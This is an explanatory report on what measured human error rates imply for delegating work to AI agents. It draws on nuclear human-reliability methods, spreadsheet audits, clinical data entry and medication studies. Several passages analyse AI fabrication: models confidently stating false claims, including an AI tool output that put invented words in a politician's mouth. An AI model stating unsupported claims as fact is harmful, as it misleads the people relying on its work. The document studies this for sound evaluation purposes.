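# What measured human error rates imply for delegating tasks to fallible AI agents

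## What error rates measure and why human and AI rates are compared

Companies, newsrooms and public bodies now give AI systems work that people used to do, such as researching reports, changing software and dealing with customers. Both people and AI systems make mistakes in this work, so anyone deciding whether to hand over a task has a reason to compare their error rates. People often note in arguments about AI reliability that humans make mistakes too, but what follows from this is less clear, because human and AI figures often count different things and equal rates do not necessarily mean equal risk.

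### The dispute

Some writers argue that critics compare AI with an imaginary faultless worker, when they should compare it with whoever would otherwise do the job. The Content Wrangler's *When Humans Hallucinate*, an essay for technical writers, responds to a billboard which argued that nobody would hire a worker who got one thing in ten wrong, so nobody should trust an AI that does. The essay replies that this argument works only if people are reliable, and that colleagues asked how a product feature works may give several explanations, some of them years out of date. Miessler's *Stop Judging AI Using Standards You Don't Apply to Humans* adds that human experts disagree with each other and, over time, with themselves. Others cite error studies compiled by Raymond Panko, a researcher on spreadsheet errors, in which simple but nontrivial mental work usually produces between one and five errors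 per hundred actions.

That argument refutes the idea that any error rate above zero disqualifies a system, but it leaves open whether the AI rate is lower than the human rate and whether either is low enough.

The best-known reply accepts that people err constantly. *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025) starts with the safeguards that societies have built against human error: casinos rotate their dealers, and hospital staff write on the limb before surgery and count the instruments afterwards. These safeguards work because human errors are fairly predictable. They occur at the edge of a person's knowledge, cluster together and increase with fatigue, and the person often admits to not knowing. Schneier and Sanders argue that large language models, the text-trained systems behind chatbots and most AI agents, err differently. Their errors occur seemingly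 at random across all subjects, and the models state falsehoods as confidently as truths. If that is right, a model with exactly the human error rate could still do more damage, because existing checks are designed to catch errors where people tend to make them.

Other critics argue that humans and language models differ in how they produce errors. Marcus writes in *Humans versus Machines* that people say false things because they lie, misremember or fail to think, whereas a language model produces true and false statements by the same statistical process, and that the existence of human error does not fix this problem. The computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi argues similarly in Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence* that the main danger is that a model has no way to represent truth and so cannot detect when it is wrong. For someone delegating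 a task, though, the mechanism matters only to the extent that it changes which errors occur, how much harm they do or who notices them, all of which researchers can measure.

The two camps contradict each other less than their tone suggests. Business Today's *Anthropic CEO says AI hallucinates less than humans now* (2025) reports that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, expressed both positions in May 2025. He said that it depends on how you measure, then guessed that models hallucinate less than people, "but they hallucinate in more surprising ways".

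People mostly want AI agents for jobs that ordinary software can't do exactly, where the realistic alternative is an employee. A stricter view rejects the human baseline altogether and holds that software should be right every time, as a calculator is. That standard seems fair for jobs that ordinary software can do exactly.

### Counting errors

An error rate is the number of errors divided by the number of opportunities for error. An opportunity may be a form field, a spreadsheet cell, a claim, an answer or a whole task, and a rate means little unless the reader knows which was counted.

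The AI error that gets the most attention is fabrication, in which an AI system states as fact something that is false or unsupported by its sources, such as an invented reference. The common term is hallucination, which OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* defines as plausible but false statements. Fabrication is slightly broader because it includes unsupported statements that happen to be true.

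An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task through a series of actions. A chatbot takes one question and returns one answer. Schneier and Sanders (2026) write in *AI & Humans* that agents can also query databases, send emails and execute financial transactions. A step is any action or decision that can be right or wrong.

Suppose an agent drafts a market report with 50 factual claims, five of them false. Before handing the report over, the agent rechecks its sources and corrects two. This is recovery, the correction of an error by whoever is doing the task. An editor then finds two of the three remaining false claims. The editor's detection rate, the share of the errors present that a reviewer finds, is two thirds. The last false claim reaches the client and is called an escaped error.

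The report's error rate depends on what is counted. One false claim in 50 is a rate of 2% per claim, but the rate per report is 100% because the only report contains an error. An advocate of AI can quote the 2% and an opponent the 100%, and both are correct. The rate also depends on when errors are counted: the rate per claim was 10% in the first draft, 6% at handover and 2% after review. Comparing an employee's published reports with an agent's first drafts could show a fivefold difference between two equally accurate workers.

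Changing the denominator can reverse a ranking in real data too. OpenAI scored answers from GPT-5 and some of its earlier models on actual ChatGPT traffic, with web browsing on, both by claim and by response. For GPT-4o, 12.9% of claims were incorrect, and 20.6% of responses contained at least one major incorrect claim. For the reasoning model o3, the figures were 12.7% and 22.0%. So o3 did better than GPT-4o by claim and worse by response, though both gaps are small and may be noise.

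GPT-4o's responses averaged 6.8 correct claims, which implies nearly eight claims in total per response. If wrong claims occurred independently, about two thirds of the responses would contain at least one, but the reported share is a fifth. This is partly because OpenAI counted only major errors at the response level. Wrong claims may also be concentrated in a few responses. The published percentages do not show how much each factor contributes.

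Defenders of AI can misuse denominators too. The Content Wrangler cites an Innocence Project figure that eyewitness misidentification played a role in roughly 69% of the convictions that DNA evidence later overturned. The figure is strong evidence that confident people can be badly wrong, but it doesn't measure how often eyewitnesses are wrong, because its denominator is overturned convictions rather than eyewitness identifications.

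### What a single rate leaves out

Even with the right denominator, an error rate measures only how often errors occur. Two workers with the same rate can differ in how severe their errors are, how easy they are to notice, and whether they cluster.

The psychologist James Reason argues in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* that the severity of an error's consequences depends more on the circumstances than on the psychology of the error. Switching on the kettle instead of the toaster causes mild embarrassment, while working the wrong control at Chernobyl helped to destroy a reactor. This applies equally to machines. An agent's permissions affect how much harm its errors can do, since the same wrong number does more harm in a payment than in a draft. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines risk as engineers do, as the probability of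 a violation multiplied by its expected severity. It leaves risk out of its overall reliability score because an average would hide rare catastrophes. In the paper's simulated customer-service test, wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations, and high-severity violations were rare in the newest models.

The evidence is most mixed on how visible errors are. The Content Wrangler holds that an AI's wrong answer shows immediately, while human errors survive for years as outdated procedures and office folklore. A 2026 case at the New York Times is hard to reconcile with that claim. According to an editors' note quoted by Willison (2026), an article attributed to the Canadian politician Pierre Poilievre words he did not use in the speech in question, and the reporter should have checked what an AI tool returned. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025)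 had people evaluate answers from several models over three rounds. As the tasks grew denser, evaluators relied more on fluency and structure, and wrong but well-formed answers passed as credible. However, both the tasks and the scoring sheets changed between rounds, so density alone cannot explain the shift.

A worker who flags doubtful items makes errors easier to find. Schneier and Sanders wrote in January 2025 that models give no such signal, which is now only partly true. Rabanser and colleagues asked agents to rate their own confidence after each task. Calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual success, has improved noticeably in recent models. But a model that succeeds on 80% of tasks and reports 80% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, and its ratings don't help a reviewer choose what to check. The reviewer needs discrimination, meaning higher confidence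 on successes than on failures. Discrimination generally improved on a customer-service test but not on GAIA, a set of research and web-browsing tasks, where it got worse in some of the latest models. Human confidence can also be misleading. Jennifer Thompson, a crime victim who had deliberately studied her attacker's face, identified Ronald Cotton with complete conviction, and he spent more than a decade in prison before DNA evidence showed that another man was guilty.

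The same error rate can affect the person who receives the work differently, depending on whether the errors cluster. If a hundred reports like the one above contain a hundred false claims spread evenly, every report has one. If the false claims are concentrated in ten reports, with ten in each, the other 90 have none, and a reader who finds one error in a bad report has good reason to look for more.

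The strong form of Schneier and Sanders's claim that AI errors lack this kind of pattern has not held up well. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave 142 people and 46 models short everyday scenarios to complete, such as whether soup on the table gets warmer or colder when Ali turns on the stove. People scored 71%, and the kinds of scenario that were hard for them were also hard for the models. For the model that matched people best, the correlation across categories was 0.89, but that model scored only 61%. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 scored higher than the human participants, at 90% and 87%, but resembled them less.

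AI errors can follow a pattern and still surprise people. *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (2025) describes a Japanese quiz question that 67% of people answered correctly with "lantern", while GPT-4o frequently answered "torch". LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, compared success rates on 400 puzzles in which the solver must infer a hidden rule from a few coloured grids. Human and model success rates on each puzzle correlated only weakly, at 0.30 to 0.34, while the model configurations correlated with each other at 0.49 to 0.82. Three of the four configurations were one model at different effort settings, which probably inflates their agreement. Still, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that models share errors, and share more of them when they are individually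 accurate or come from the same developer. A manager's sense of which tasks are easy comes from years of working with people, so it is a poor guide to where an agent will fail.

An AI agent may not fail on the same tasks each time. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time might always fail the same two tasks in ten, or might fail every task one time in five. To distinguish these cases, Rabanser and colleagues run each task repeatedly and average (2p − 1)² over the tasks, where p is the success rate on one task. The agent with fixed failures scores 1, and the agent with scattered failures scores 0.36. With five runs per task, consistency remained low across 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. This is probably the best current support for the complaint that AI errors are unpredictable, though it concerns repeated attempts at one task, whereas Schneier and Sanders were writing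 about errors across subjects.

### Slips, mistakes and fabrications

Researchers also classify human errors by whether they began in the plan or in its execution. *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors* (2008) sets out the usual scheme. A wrong plan is a mistake, even if the person carries it out well. If the plan is right but the execution goes wrong, the error is a slip, such as typing the wrong number, or a lapse, which is typically a failure of memory. In Reason's medical examples, a physician who writes 5 milligrams instead of 0.5 has made a slip, while one who uses the wrong formula to adjust an antibiotic for a patient with kidney disease has made a mistake.

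The physician who slipped may recognise the wrong dose on seeing it, but the one with the wrong formula can recheck the arithmetic repeatedly and find nothing wrong. Faulty planning also tends to leave few traces in the finished work, so inspectors who look only at the spreadsheet will probably miss many errors, perhaps most, according to the 2008 paper.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models guess when uncertain, much as students do in a hard exam, because training and testing reward a guess over an admission of uncertainty. On this account, a model that invents a reference is at fault for answering at all. The error is therefore closer to what Reason calls a rule-based mistake, the misapplication of a normally good rule, than to a slip, in which a sound plan, such as supporting a claim with a source, is carried out wrongly.

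Reason's scheme fits model errors imperfectly, because it begins with what a person intended and Marcus denies that models intend anything. The classification still works for a reviewer. A fabricated reference has an author, a title and a year in the right order, so proofreading will not expose it, and someone has to look for the source. Agents can also make errors much more like slips, such as making a correct edit in the wrong file, and a second look may be enough to catch those.

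People and AI models can make the same kinds of mistakes. When LeGris and colleagues reconstructed the wrong rules that led to failed puzzle attempts, they found that both people and models settled on rules that were too simple or fitted only some of the examples. The most common error in both was relying on the wrong feature of the puzzle. Their method could reproduce only about half of the human errors, and the other half may follow a different pattern.

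Anyone basing a decision on the comparison therefore needs answers to three questions. How do human and AI error rates compare when both count the same errors over the same opportunities? How do small error rates per step add up over hundreds of steps, given that people and agents both correct some of their own errors? How many errors remain after review? A favorable answer to one question does not settle the others. An agent that gets fewer claims wrong than an employee can still deliver worse work if it runs unattended for longer, or if it makes errors that the reviewer never learned to look for.

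## Human error probabilities in safety engineering

Engineers in nuclear power and the process industries have estimated human error probabilities for decades. A risk study of a nuclear plant estimates how likely a chain of failures, such as a pipe breaking and then a backup pump failing to start, is to damage the reactor. If an operator has to open a valve by hand during that chain, the study needs the probability that the operator will fail to do so, as well as the probability that the pump will fail. Leaving out the operator's probability would mean assuming the operator never fails, which is hard to defend when human error plays a role in over half of major incidents, according to the Energy Institute's *Estimating human error probabilities in quantitative risk assessment* (2026).

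The study uses the human error probability, the chance that a person gets a defined task wrong on one attempt. In principle, engineers could calculate it by dividing failures by attempts, but plants seldom recorded the attempts, so engineers developed methods to estimate it. *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)*, a draft report by Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), counts about fifty such methods worldwide and acknowledges that many lack a strong basis in data.

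### THERP, HEART and SPAR-H

In THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, an analyst splits a job into small steps to estimate how likely errors are. *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980) sets out the procedure. The analyst describes the plant, the staff and the task, identifies steps where errors are likely, and looks up a probability for each in tables of errors such as misreading a display or leaving a valve out of a written sequence. The analyst then estimates how likely each error is to go uncorrected, and what happens if it does.

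Suppose a technician must pick the right valve, close it and log the change, with error probabilities of 0.001, 0.003 and 0.002 (invented values). The chance of getting everything right is 0.999 × 0.997 × 0.998, or about 0.994, so about six jobs in a thousand contain an error. A missing log entry may do no harm, though, and the plant's risk depends only on uncorrected errors that disable something. The handbook also adjusts for dependence, the tendency of a checker to fail where the first worker failed.

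Swain and Guttmann based their human error probabilities on plant experience, simulators, military and industrial data, laboratory tasks and expert opinion. They say these probabilities should be good enough to compare different arrangements within a plant and to make rough comparisons among plants, which is a more modest purpose than supplying a general human error rate.

HEART, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique, starts from the task as a whole. Its originator, Jerry Williams, first proposed it in 1985. The analyst picks one of nine generic task types, each with a nominal error probability, and then decides which of 38 error-producing conditions are present. As Bell and Williams (2016), in *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles*, explain, each condition has a multiplier, which is the most it could be expected to change the nominal value. The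 analyst judges what share of that maximum applies and calculates:

error probability = nominal value × the product, over all conditions, of [(multiplier − 1) × share applying + 1]

For example, an inexperienced worker might perform a procedure-guided task with a nominal error probability of 0.003. Inexperience has a multiplier of 3, and the analyst judges that 0.4 of the maximum effect applies. The resulting factor is (3 − 1) × 0.4 + 1 = 1.8, which raises the probability to 0.0054. If the worker also has to hurry, the analyst adds time pressure, which has a multiplier of 11. With a share of 0.5, its factor is 6, and the probability becomes 0.0324. That is about one failure in 31 attempts, compared with one in 333 at the nominal value.

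No instrument measures the share, so another analyst could judge the time pressure at 0.2 and get an error probability of 0.016, half the first estimate, for the same worker doing the same job.

SPAR-H, a method for NRC analysts, has only two starting values. The reference page *SPAR-H* gives these as 0.01 for diagnosis (working out what is happening and how to respond) and 0.001 for action (carrying out a known procedure). The analyst multiplies the starting value by a number for each of eight factors, including available time, stress and complexity. Boring and Blackman write that these multipliers typically correspond to nominal, degraded and severely degraded performance, and that a few reflect better performance than usual. NRC guidance adds a correction for dependence and a minimum value.

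The 0.001 figure comes from error rates for simple acts such as pressing a button or turning a dial, so it excludes the chance of choosing the wrong action. An operator who has to diagnose a fault and then respond starts with an error probability of about 0.011, of which diagnosis contributes 0.01.

### How well the multipliers hold up

Bell and Williams searched some 25,000 papers and other sources for evidence on HEART's conditions. They kept only the 180 papers that reported experiments with at least ten participants per experimental condition, a sample representative of working people, and usable error counts. From these they judged 32 of the 38 HEART conditions fit for purpose, revised the other six, and added two. The new conditions are distraction, which multiplies the error probability by up to 4, and time of day, which multiplies it by 2.4 between the best hour and the worst.

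The figure of 32 overstates the evidence, because it includes conditions for which the review found no new evidence either way. Williams was also reviewing his own method, and his consultancy paid part of the cost. Some multipliers rest on very little evidence. The one for having an unnecessary extra person on the team is based on two old studies and a newer one, in which driving-test candidates failed more often when another candidate was in the car. The effect of age is better supported, by some 15 papers. Bell and Williams say they are unsure how large the effects are, but have little doubt that they exist or about which are larger. Time pressure multiplies the chance of error by about 11 and boredom by about 1.4, so a manager can be fairly sure that time pressure is the one to fix first.

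Multiplying the effects of different conditions is a separate assumption, and the evidence is mostly against it. Xing and colleagues identified over two hundred papers in which researchers varied two or more conditions separately and together. In most of the data they reviewed, adding the individual effects predicted the combined effect well, while multiplying them tended to overestimate it. An analysis of 31 papers by Liu and Liu, which the draft summarises, reached the same conclusion. The NRC's newer method therefore adds the amounts by which each condition's multiplier exceeds 1. In the HEART example, the multipliers were 1.8 and 6. Multiplying them gives 10.8, but adding the excesses gives 1 + 0.8 + 5 = 6.8, which lowers the error probability from 0.032 to 0.020.

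The gap widens as more conditions apply. If the task were also completely unfamiliar, which HEART rates at ×17, multiplication would give a failure probability of 0.55, or more than half of attempts, and addition would give 0.068, or about one in fifteen.

Addition also has exceptions. In some of the data, mental fatigue had little effect on simple tasks but increased errors on complex ones. When one task nearly fills a person's working memory, a second task that also needs it can raise the error rate above the sum of the two tasks' separate rates.

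### What the counts show

IDHEAS-DATA is the NRC's attempt to base such estimates on observed errors. It gathers results from plant records, training simulators, other industries and laboratory experiments, and sorts them by the kind of mental work that failed and the conditions at the time. The draft warns that nobody had independently verified its data points and advises practitioners to check them before use. The NRC published the final version, *The Integrated Human Event Analysis System* (2025), in January and followed it in July with *A Human Error Handbook and Verification of IDHEAS-DATA* (2025).

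The table lists error rates from the draft by Xing and colleagues alongside the starting values of HEART and SPAR-H. An opportunity is one attempt at the named task.

| Task | Error rate | How obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Operating a local valve, a frequent task (step forgotten) | 1 in 1,470 (0.07%) | Plant records |
| Choosing a control on a panel with similar ones in reach | 7 in 8,058 (0.09%) | Plant records |
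| Carrying out a known action | 0.1% | SPAR-H starting value |
| Operating a circuit breaker in a switchgear cabinet | 1 in 490 (0.2%) | Plant records |
| Following a procedure | 0.3% | HEART nominal value |
| Diagnosing a fault | 1% | SPAR-H starting value |
| Working at a local control station, ideal conditions | 2% | Estimate |
| Reassembling a component | 1 in 36 (2.8%) | Plant records |
| Connecting a cable from a test facility to a control cabinet | 1 in 33 (3.0%) | Plant records |
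| Reading back a radio message with 17 elements | 32% | Recorded radio traffic |
| Working at local control stations, poor displays and scattered locations | 57% | Estimate |
| Starting emergency cooling while gauges mislead | 7 in 10 (70%) | Simulator |

Preischl and Hellmich (2013), in *Human error probabilities from operational experience of German nuclear power plants*, took errors from the reports that German plants must file about safety-related events and worked out how often staff had performed the same task. Preischl and Hellmich (2016) added 30 estimates. The rates for frequent, familiar operations are close to one error per thousand. Besides the valve and the panel control, examples include 3 skipped steps in 3,067 opportunities and 2 cases in 2,088 of staff misremembering something they knew professionally.

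These are among the best human error rates available because they divide errors by an actual count of attempts, but they have biases in both directions. An error that somebody caught and corrected may never have reached the reporting system, so the true rate of first-attempt errors is probably higher. However, a method that starts from reported events tends to miss tasks at which nobody failed, which pushes the collected rates up. Xing and colleagues could not tell which tasks a second person had checked.

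The error counts are also small. The German safety organisation GRS describes using Bayes' method to turn them into probabilities, and the rates in the NRC draft match a standard version of that method. It gives a range of about 0.04% to 0.17% for the true error rate when there are 7 errors in 8,058 operations, and 0.007% to 0.3% when there is 1 error in 1,470. The second range is wide enough to cover most of the differences among the routine tasks in the table.

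A low error rate can rise quickly within one kind of task. Pilots repeat air traffic controllers' instructions over the radio so that the controller can catch misunderstandings. An analysis of thousands of transmissions by Prinzo and colleagues, as tabulated in the NRC draft, found errors in 3.6% of readbacks when the message had five elements, 11% when it had 11, 32% when it had 17 and more than half when it had over 20. If each element carried the same independent risk, the rate for 17 elements would be only about 12%. The risk per element therefore roughly tripled between five and 17 elements, presumably because pilots had to hold the whole message in memory. Flying experience made no difference. According to the FAA, the US aviation regulator, studies from the 1990s had already found more errors with more complex messages and led to advice that controllers should send shorter ones.

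The draft's warning also deserves attention because its readback figures seem inconsistent. The text gives an error rate of 30% at a complexity of 12, while the table, for what appears to be the same research, gives 11% at 11 elements and 23% at 15. Both show errors rising steeply with complexity, but the exact percentages need checking against the original study.

Interruptions can make people lose their place in a procedure without making them worse at carrying out each step. Altmann and colleagues trained people to perform a fixed sequence of steps on a computer from memory, then interrupted them. Participants lost their place 2% of the time without an interruption, 4% after a three-second interruption, 10% after 13 seconds and 14% after 22 seconds. The rate at which they picked the right step but carried it out wrongly stayed at 2%. Someone resuming a long procedure would therefore gain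 more from a marker showing the last completed step than from a reminder to be careful.

The draft also compares error rates for different kinds of mental work under the best conditions available. Noticing signals and carrying out actions had error rates between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. Understanding a situation, which mostly meant diagnosis, had rates between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. Decision errors occurred at a rate of about 1 in 100, based on only a few data points. These results fit SPAR-H's tenfold gap between action and diagnosis. The gap matters when comparing people with AI agents because most of the work people want to delegate is closer to diagnosis than to pressing buttons.

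### Testing the predictions

The hardest test in the draft comes from an international benchmarking study. Crews of operators worked through simulated emergencies while analysts tried to predict how often they would fail. In one scenario, the plant lost its supply of water to the steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor, and the crews had to start emergency cooling before the generators boiled dry. The procedure was to start it when the water fell to a set level, but two of the three gauges had failed and showed a steady reading just above that level. A crew that followed the procedure literally would never have started the cooling.

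Seven of the ten crews failed. Fourteen teams of analysts had received the scenario and the procedures in advance, and most of them predicted a far lower probability of failure. Their methods varied, but most teams didn't foresee that the false readings would hide the problem from the crew, and a multiplier can't correct for a condition that analysts haven't identified.

Ten crews are enough to reveal an error of that size, but checking a prediction of 0.001 would take several thousand attempts, so simulator studies test these methods mainly on difficult scenarios. The low values for routine tasks depend on records like the German ones. Simulators seem to reproduce real behaviour fairly well. In six real accidents with a large leak in a steam generator tube, operators took 18.5 minutes on average to isolate the damaged generator. In four sets of simulator runs of the basic accident, the averages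 ranged from 13.8 to 19.8 minutes. These figures only measure speed, however, and crews that respond equally fast could still make errors at different rates.

Bell and Williams cite more favorable validation studies, which concluded that HEART's quick estimates broadly correlate with known data and give insights equivalent to those from more complicated methods. A correlation means that the method tends to rank tasks in the right order, but it could do that even if every probability were five times too high. The order is often enough for an engineer choosing between two control panels, but judging whether an AI agent makes fewer errors than an employee also requires accurate probabilities.

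Analysts also disagree with each other. In a European benchmark exercise in the 1980s, each team first chose which human failures to quantify. The teams chose different ones, so their probabilities weren't directly comparable. Even after the organisers defined the failure for everyone, the estimates differed considerably. One reason is that different methods divide a job into pieces of different sizes before assigning a probability to each. The size of the pieces also affects how errors add up over long tasks.

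Where counts are missing, analysts rely on expert judgement, which can exaggerate the effect of training. In the NRC draft, experts estimated that operators with poor training would misinterpret a procedure 20 times as often as those with good training. In observed data on decision errors, poor training or experience raised error rates by a factor of two to three. For errors in carrying out actions, the experts' factor was about 10 and the observed one was 2 to 5. The tasks compared don't match exactly, but the experts' factor was larger in both cases. Analysts still use expert judgement. *Quantitative Assessment of Human Error Probabilities and PSF Multipliers for Railway* (Yang, Kang and Kim, 2026), for example, takes its error probabilities and multipliers from experts' estimates.

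### From control rooms to offices

Bell and Williams argue that HEART applies wherever human reliability matters, because each multiplier draws on studies from many settings. Analysts have used it in healthcare and rail, and one study applied it to data entry in radiotherapy. This breadth of evidence and use is a reasonable case for borrowing the multipliers. An office that puts its staff under much more time pressure should expect more errors, for much the same reasons as a control room.

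The starting values are harder to apply to office work. The NRC's conditions for the lowest error rates include enough time, checks by both the worker and a colleague or supervisor, and no known condition that makes errors more likely. Hardly any data source meets all of these conditions, even in nuclear plants, and few offices would come close. Someone writing a report between meetings while messages arrive is constantly interrupted. In the draft's data, interruptions raised error rates by a factor of 2 to 10 for noticing signals and carrying out actions, but only 1.2 to 3 for understanding a situation, and they improved decision-making.

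The tasks differ too. Control-room staff train repeatedly for a limited set of events and have written procedures for most of them. Experts who estimated error probabilities for one of the NRC's methods assumed that operators follow those procedures and reach the right diagnosis if they have the right information. Xing and colleagues warn that this assumption may not hold even for work elsewhere in the plant. The assumption is a poor fit for an analyst asked to judge whether a market is growing, because finding the right information is most of the analyst's job and no procedure defines the correct answer.

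Defenders of AI cite Panko's figures of one to five errors per hundred simple mental actions, which are 10 to 50 times the German rate for routine operations. Some of that gap must come from differences in how errors are counted, because a plant reports an error only if it led to an event worth reporting, whereas a researcher checking a spreadsheet can count every wrong cell.

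## Human error rates in experiments and audits of office, clinical and scholarly work

Panko's range of 1% to 5% describes the errors left in finished work after people have fixed the ones they noticed. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) applies it to tasks such as writing, calculating and programming. *Thinking is Bad* (Panko, 2008) gives an error rate of 0.2% to 0.5% for mechanical actions such as typing or pointing to a cell, and 2% to 5% for composing a sentence, a formula or a line of code. The second rate is ten times the first, the same ratio as between diagnosis and action in SPAR-H, but both of Panko's rates are two to five times higher than the corresponding SPAR-H rates.

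### Code and spreadsheets

The error rates for code are based on the most data. In four collections covering about 10,000 industrial inspections, inspectors found faults in 1.9% to 3.7% of lines. Inspection comes before most testing, so these rates describe the code that programmers hand over, and customers receive fewer faults. *Spreadsheet Errors* (Panko, 2000) reports that about 0.1% to 0.3% of lines still contain faults after several stages of testing.

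Companies rarely test spreadsheets thoroughly. In 14 laboratory experiments, 967 people working alone built spreadsheets from word problems, and on average 3.9% of their cells were wrong. The problems had known solutions, so the researchers could count every error. Most participants were students, though. Of the 998 people in the experiments that Panko had tabulated by 2000, 838 were undergraduates and 61 were experienced developers. In one experiment, nine of the experienced developers built 27 spreadsheets, 63% of which contained errors, and every developer made at least one error.

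Powell, Baker and Lawson (2008), in *A critical review of the literature on spreadsheet errors*, warn against applying laboratory error rates to real spreadsheets, which are usually larger, developed by teams over a long time, and used repeatedly. Repeated use gives people more chances to find errors, but also more chances to introduce them. In one experiment described in the review, participants returned to their own spreadsheets to change some inputs. Only 13 of 70 corrected any errors, and the total number of errors rose.

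Three experiments that recorded errors as participants entered formulas found 11% to 21% of cells wrong, but people correct most such errors immediately. These rates are therefore the right comparison for an agent's first attempts.

Panko combines six sets of intensive inspections of spreadsheets in actual use, which found errors in 94% of 85 spreadsheets. Powell and colleagues object to the largest set, 30 financial models audited by a consultancy, because the auditors examined early versions, which the developers later revised six times on average, and counted "issues" to discuss, which may or may not have been errors. Excluding those 30 lowers the rate only slightly, to 91% (50 of 55).

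The objection is more serious for an older average of Panko's, an error rate of 5.2% of cells. That average came from 43 spreadsheets, and 30 of them were the same models with issues in 6.9% of their formulas. When Powell's team later discussed 381 issues it had found with the developers, only 117 turned out to be errors. If the same share of the consultancy's issues were errors, its 6.9% would fall to about 2%, close to the 1.2% to 2.5% that Panko now cites from the most thorough inspections.

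The choice of spreadsheets could also have inflated the 94%. Commercial auditors examined 75 of the 85, and clients probably pay for an audit mainly when a model is large or worries them. But the auditors' counting rules tend to lower the figure. One firm counted a spreadsheet as wrong only if its results were off by at least 5%, another counted only major errors, and tax inspectors counted only errors that increased the tax due. Panko also left out older audits because their methods were weak. With those included, his table from 2000 shows errors in 24% of 367 spreadsheets, though 273 of these came from a single tax inspection. The 94% is therefore a reasonable guide to large models under close inspection but not to the average office spreadsheet.

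Powell, Lawson and Baker audited a better-documented sample of 50 spreadsheets in use at various organisations. Their later paper, *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets* (2008), reports that the audit found errors in 0.8% to 1.8% of formula cells, depending on the definition of error. *Error Estimation in Large Spreadsheets using Bayesian Statistics* (Bradley and McDaid, 2009) reports that 1.79% of the 270,722 formulas had some error, including risky practices such as typing a number into a formula. Only 0.87% gave a wrong result, less than a quarter of the laboratory rate.

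Some of that difference must come from how thoroughly the auditors checked. They spent an average of 3.25 hours on each spreadsheet, or about 1,700 formulas an hour, although many formulas were copies that needed little separate attention. The inspections that found error rates of 1.2% to 2.5% took about a week each. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010) adds that the method may have missed the kinds of error that auditing software can't flag. Powell's team also had no access to the developers, and sometimes accepted a suspicious formula because they couldn't be sure it was wrong. The 0.87% figure is therefore best read as a minimum.

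Each mistake produced about ten wrong cells on average, because people copy formulas down a column. The same counting problem arises when an agent copies one faulty formula a hundred times, which could count as one error or a hundred.

The follow-up audit covered 25 spreadsheets from five organisations, and this time the developers confirmed each error. Nine spreadsheets had no errors, and six had only errors that didn't change any result, often because the wrong cell contained the same value as the right one. The other ten had at least one error that changed a result, and the largest error exceeded $100 million. The developers had volunteered spreadsheets that they understood well, so these spreadsheets were probably better than average.

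Five of the nine clean spreadsheets came from one small consulting firm. *In Pursuit of Spreadsheet Excellence* (2008) argues that this could not have happened by chance and that the firm must have repeatedly checked its spreadsheets cell by cell or used some equally good process. If so, the firm's staff may make errors at the usual rate but remove them before anyone else sees the work. High stakes did not produce the same care elsewhere. The spreadsheets that a large financial firm used to calculate billions of dollars in tax liabilities were full of errors, while a staffing spreadsheet for a medical practice was nearly perfect.

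### Copying and extracting data

Typing data from a form into a database is one of the most accurate office tasks researchers have measured. *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research* (Garza, Williams and colleagues, 2023) pooled results from 93 papers on medical studies, after removing a few outliers.

| Method | Pooled error rate per field | Range across databases |
|---|---|---|
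| Two people type the data and a third resolves differences | 0.14% | 0.04% to 0.33% |
| One person types the data | 0.29% | 0.04% to 6.5% |
| Software reads scanned forms | 0.74% | 0.02% to 3.6% |
| A person extracts the data from medical records | 6.57% | 0.7% to 27.8% |

Double entry appears to halve the error rate, but most of the papers did not compare methods directly, so other differences between the studies may explain part of the gap. Teams with low error rates are also more likely to publish them, and different counting rules can change a rate by a factor of two or more. The latest paper dates from 2008, before web forms with automatic checks became the norm.

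Error rates also vary greatly among people using the same system. *Development of a data collection and management system in West Africa* describes a project in which staff at four sites entered all data twice. Before correction, 0.015% of entries were wrong at the best site and 2.12% at the worst, a rate about 140 times as high. The share of patients with at least one error in their data ranged from 8% to 44% across sites. The reported final error rate was zero at every site, but comparing two entries can't reveal an error that both typists made or one that was already on the form.

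Extraction from medical records has an error rate of 6.57%, more than 20 times the 0.29% for single entry. A typist copies a value from a marked box, whereas someone reading a patient's record has to find the right value and decide whether it answers the question on the form. Most research that people delegate to AI agents is more like extraction, so 6.57% is a more relevant human baseline. Garza and colleagues had some trouble extracting data from the papers they reviewed. When the main reader reread a tenth of the papers at least a year later, the two readings had 97% agreement on the number of fields but only 85% on the number of errors.

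### Giving medicines

Hospital researchers often measure medication errors by watching nurses at work. *Observational study on medication administration errors at a University Hospital in Brazil* defines the usual denominator for the error rate as every dose given plus every dose omitted. A dose with several errors counts once.

In *The impact of a novel medication scanner on administration errors*, a study involving 19 nurses, trained observers followed drug rounds in a hospital before and after it introduced a scanner. Before the scanner, 739 of 1,069 doses had an error, a rate of 69.1%. Almost all of these were doses given at the wrong time, and without them the rate falls to 4.8%, or 51 doses. Only one patient received the wrong dose. Another 17 doses were omitted, nine of them because the ward had run out of the medicine, which is hard to call an error by the nurse.

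*Clinical and economic impact of medication administration errors among neonates* reports an almost identical overall error rate, 68.0% of 1,093 doses given to newborns in intensive care, but the errors were very different. Observers recorded one wrong drug, 219 wrong doses and 272 medicines given at the wrong speed. Only 193 errors concerned timing, so at least half of all doses had some other kind of error. A manager who saw only the two overall rates would conclude that the wards were equally safe.

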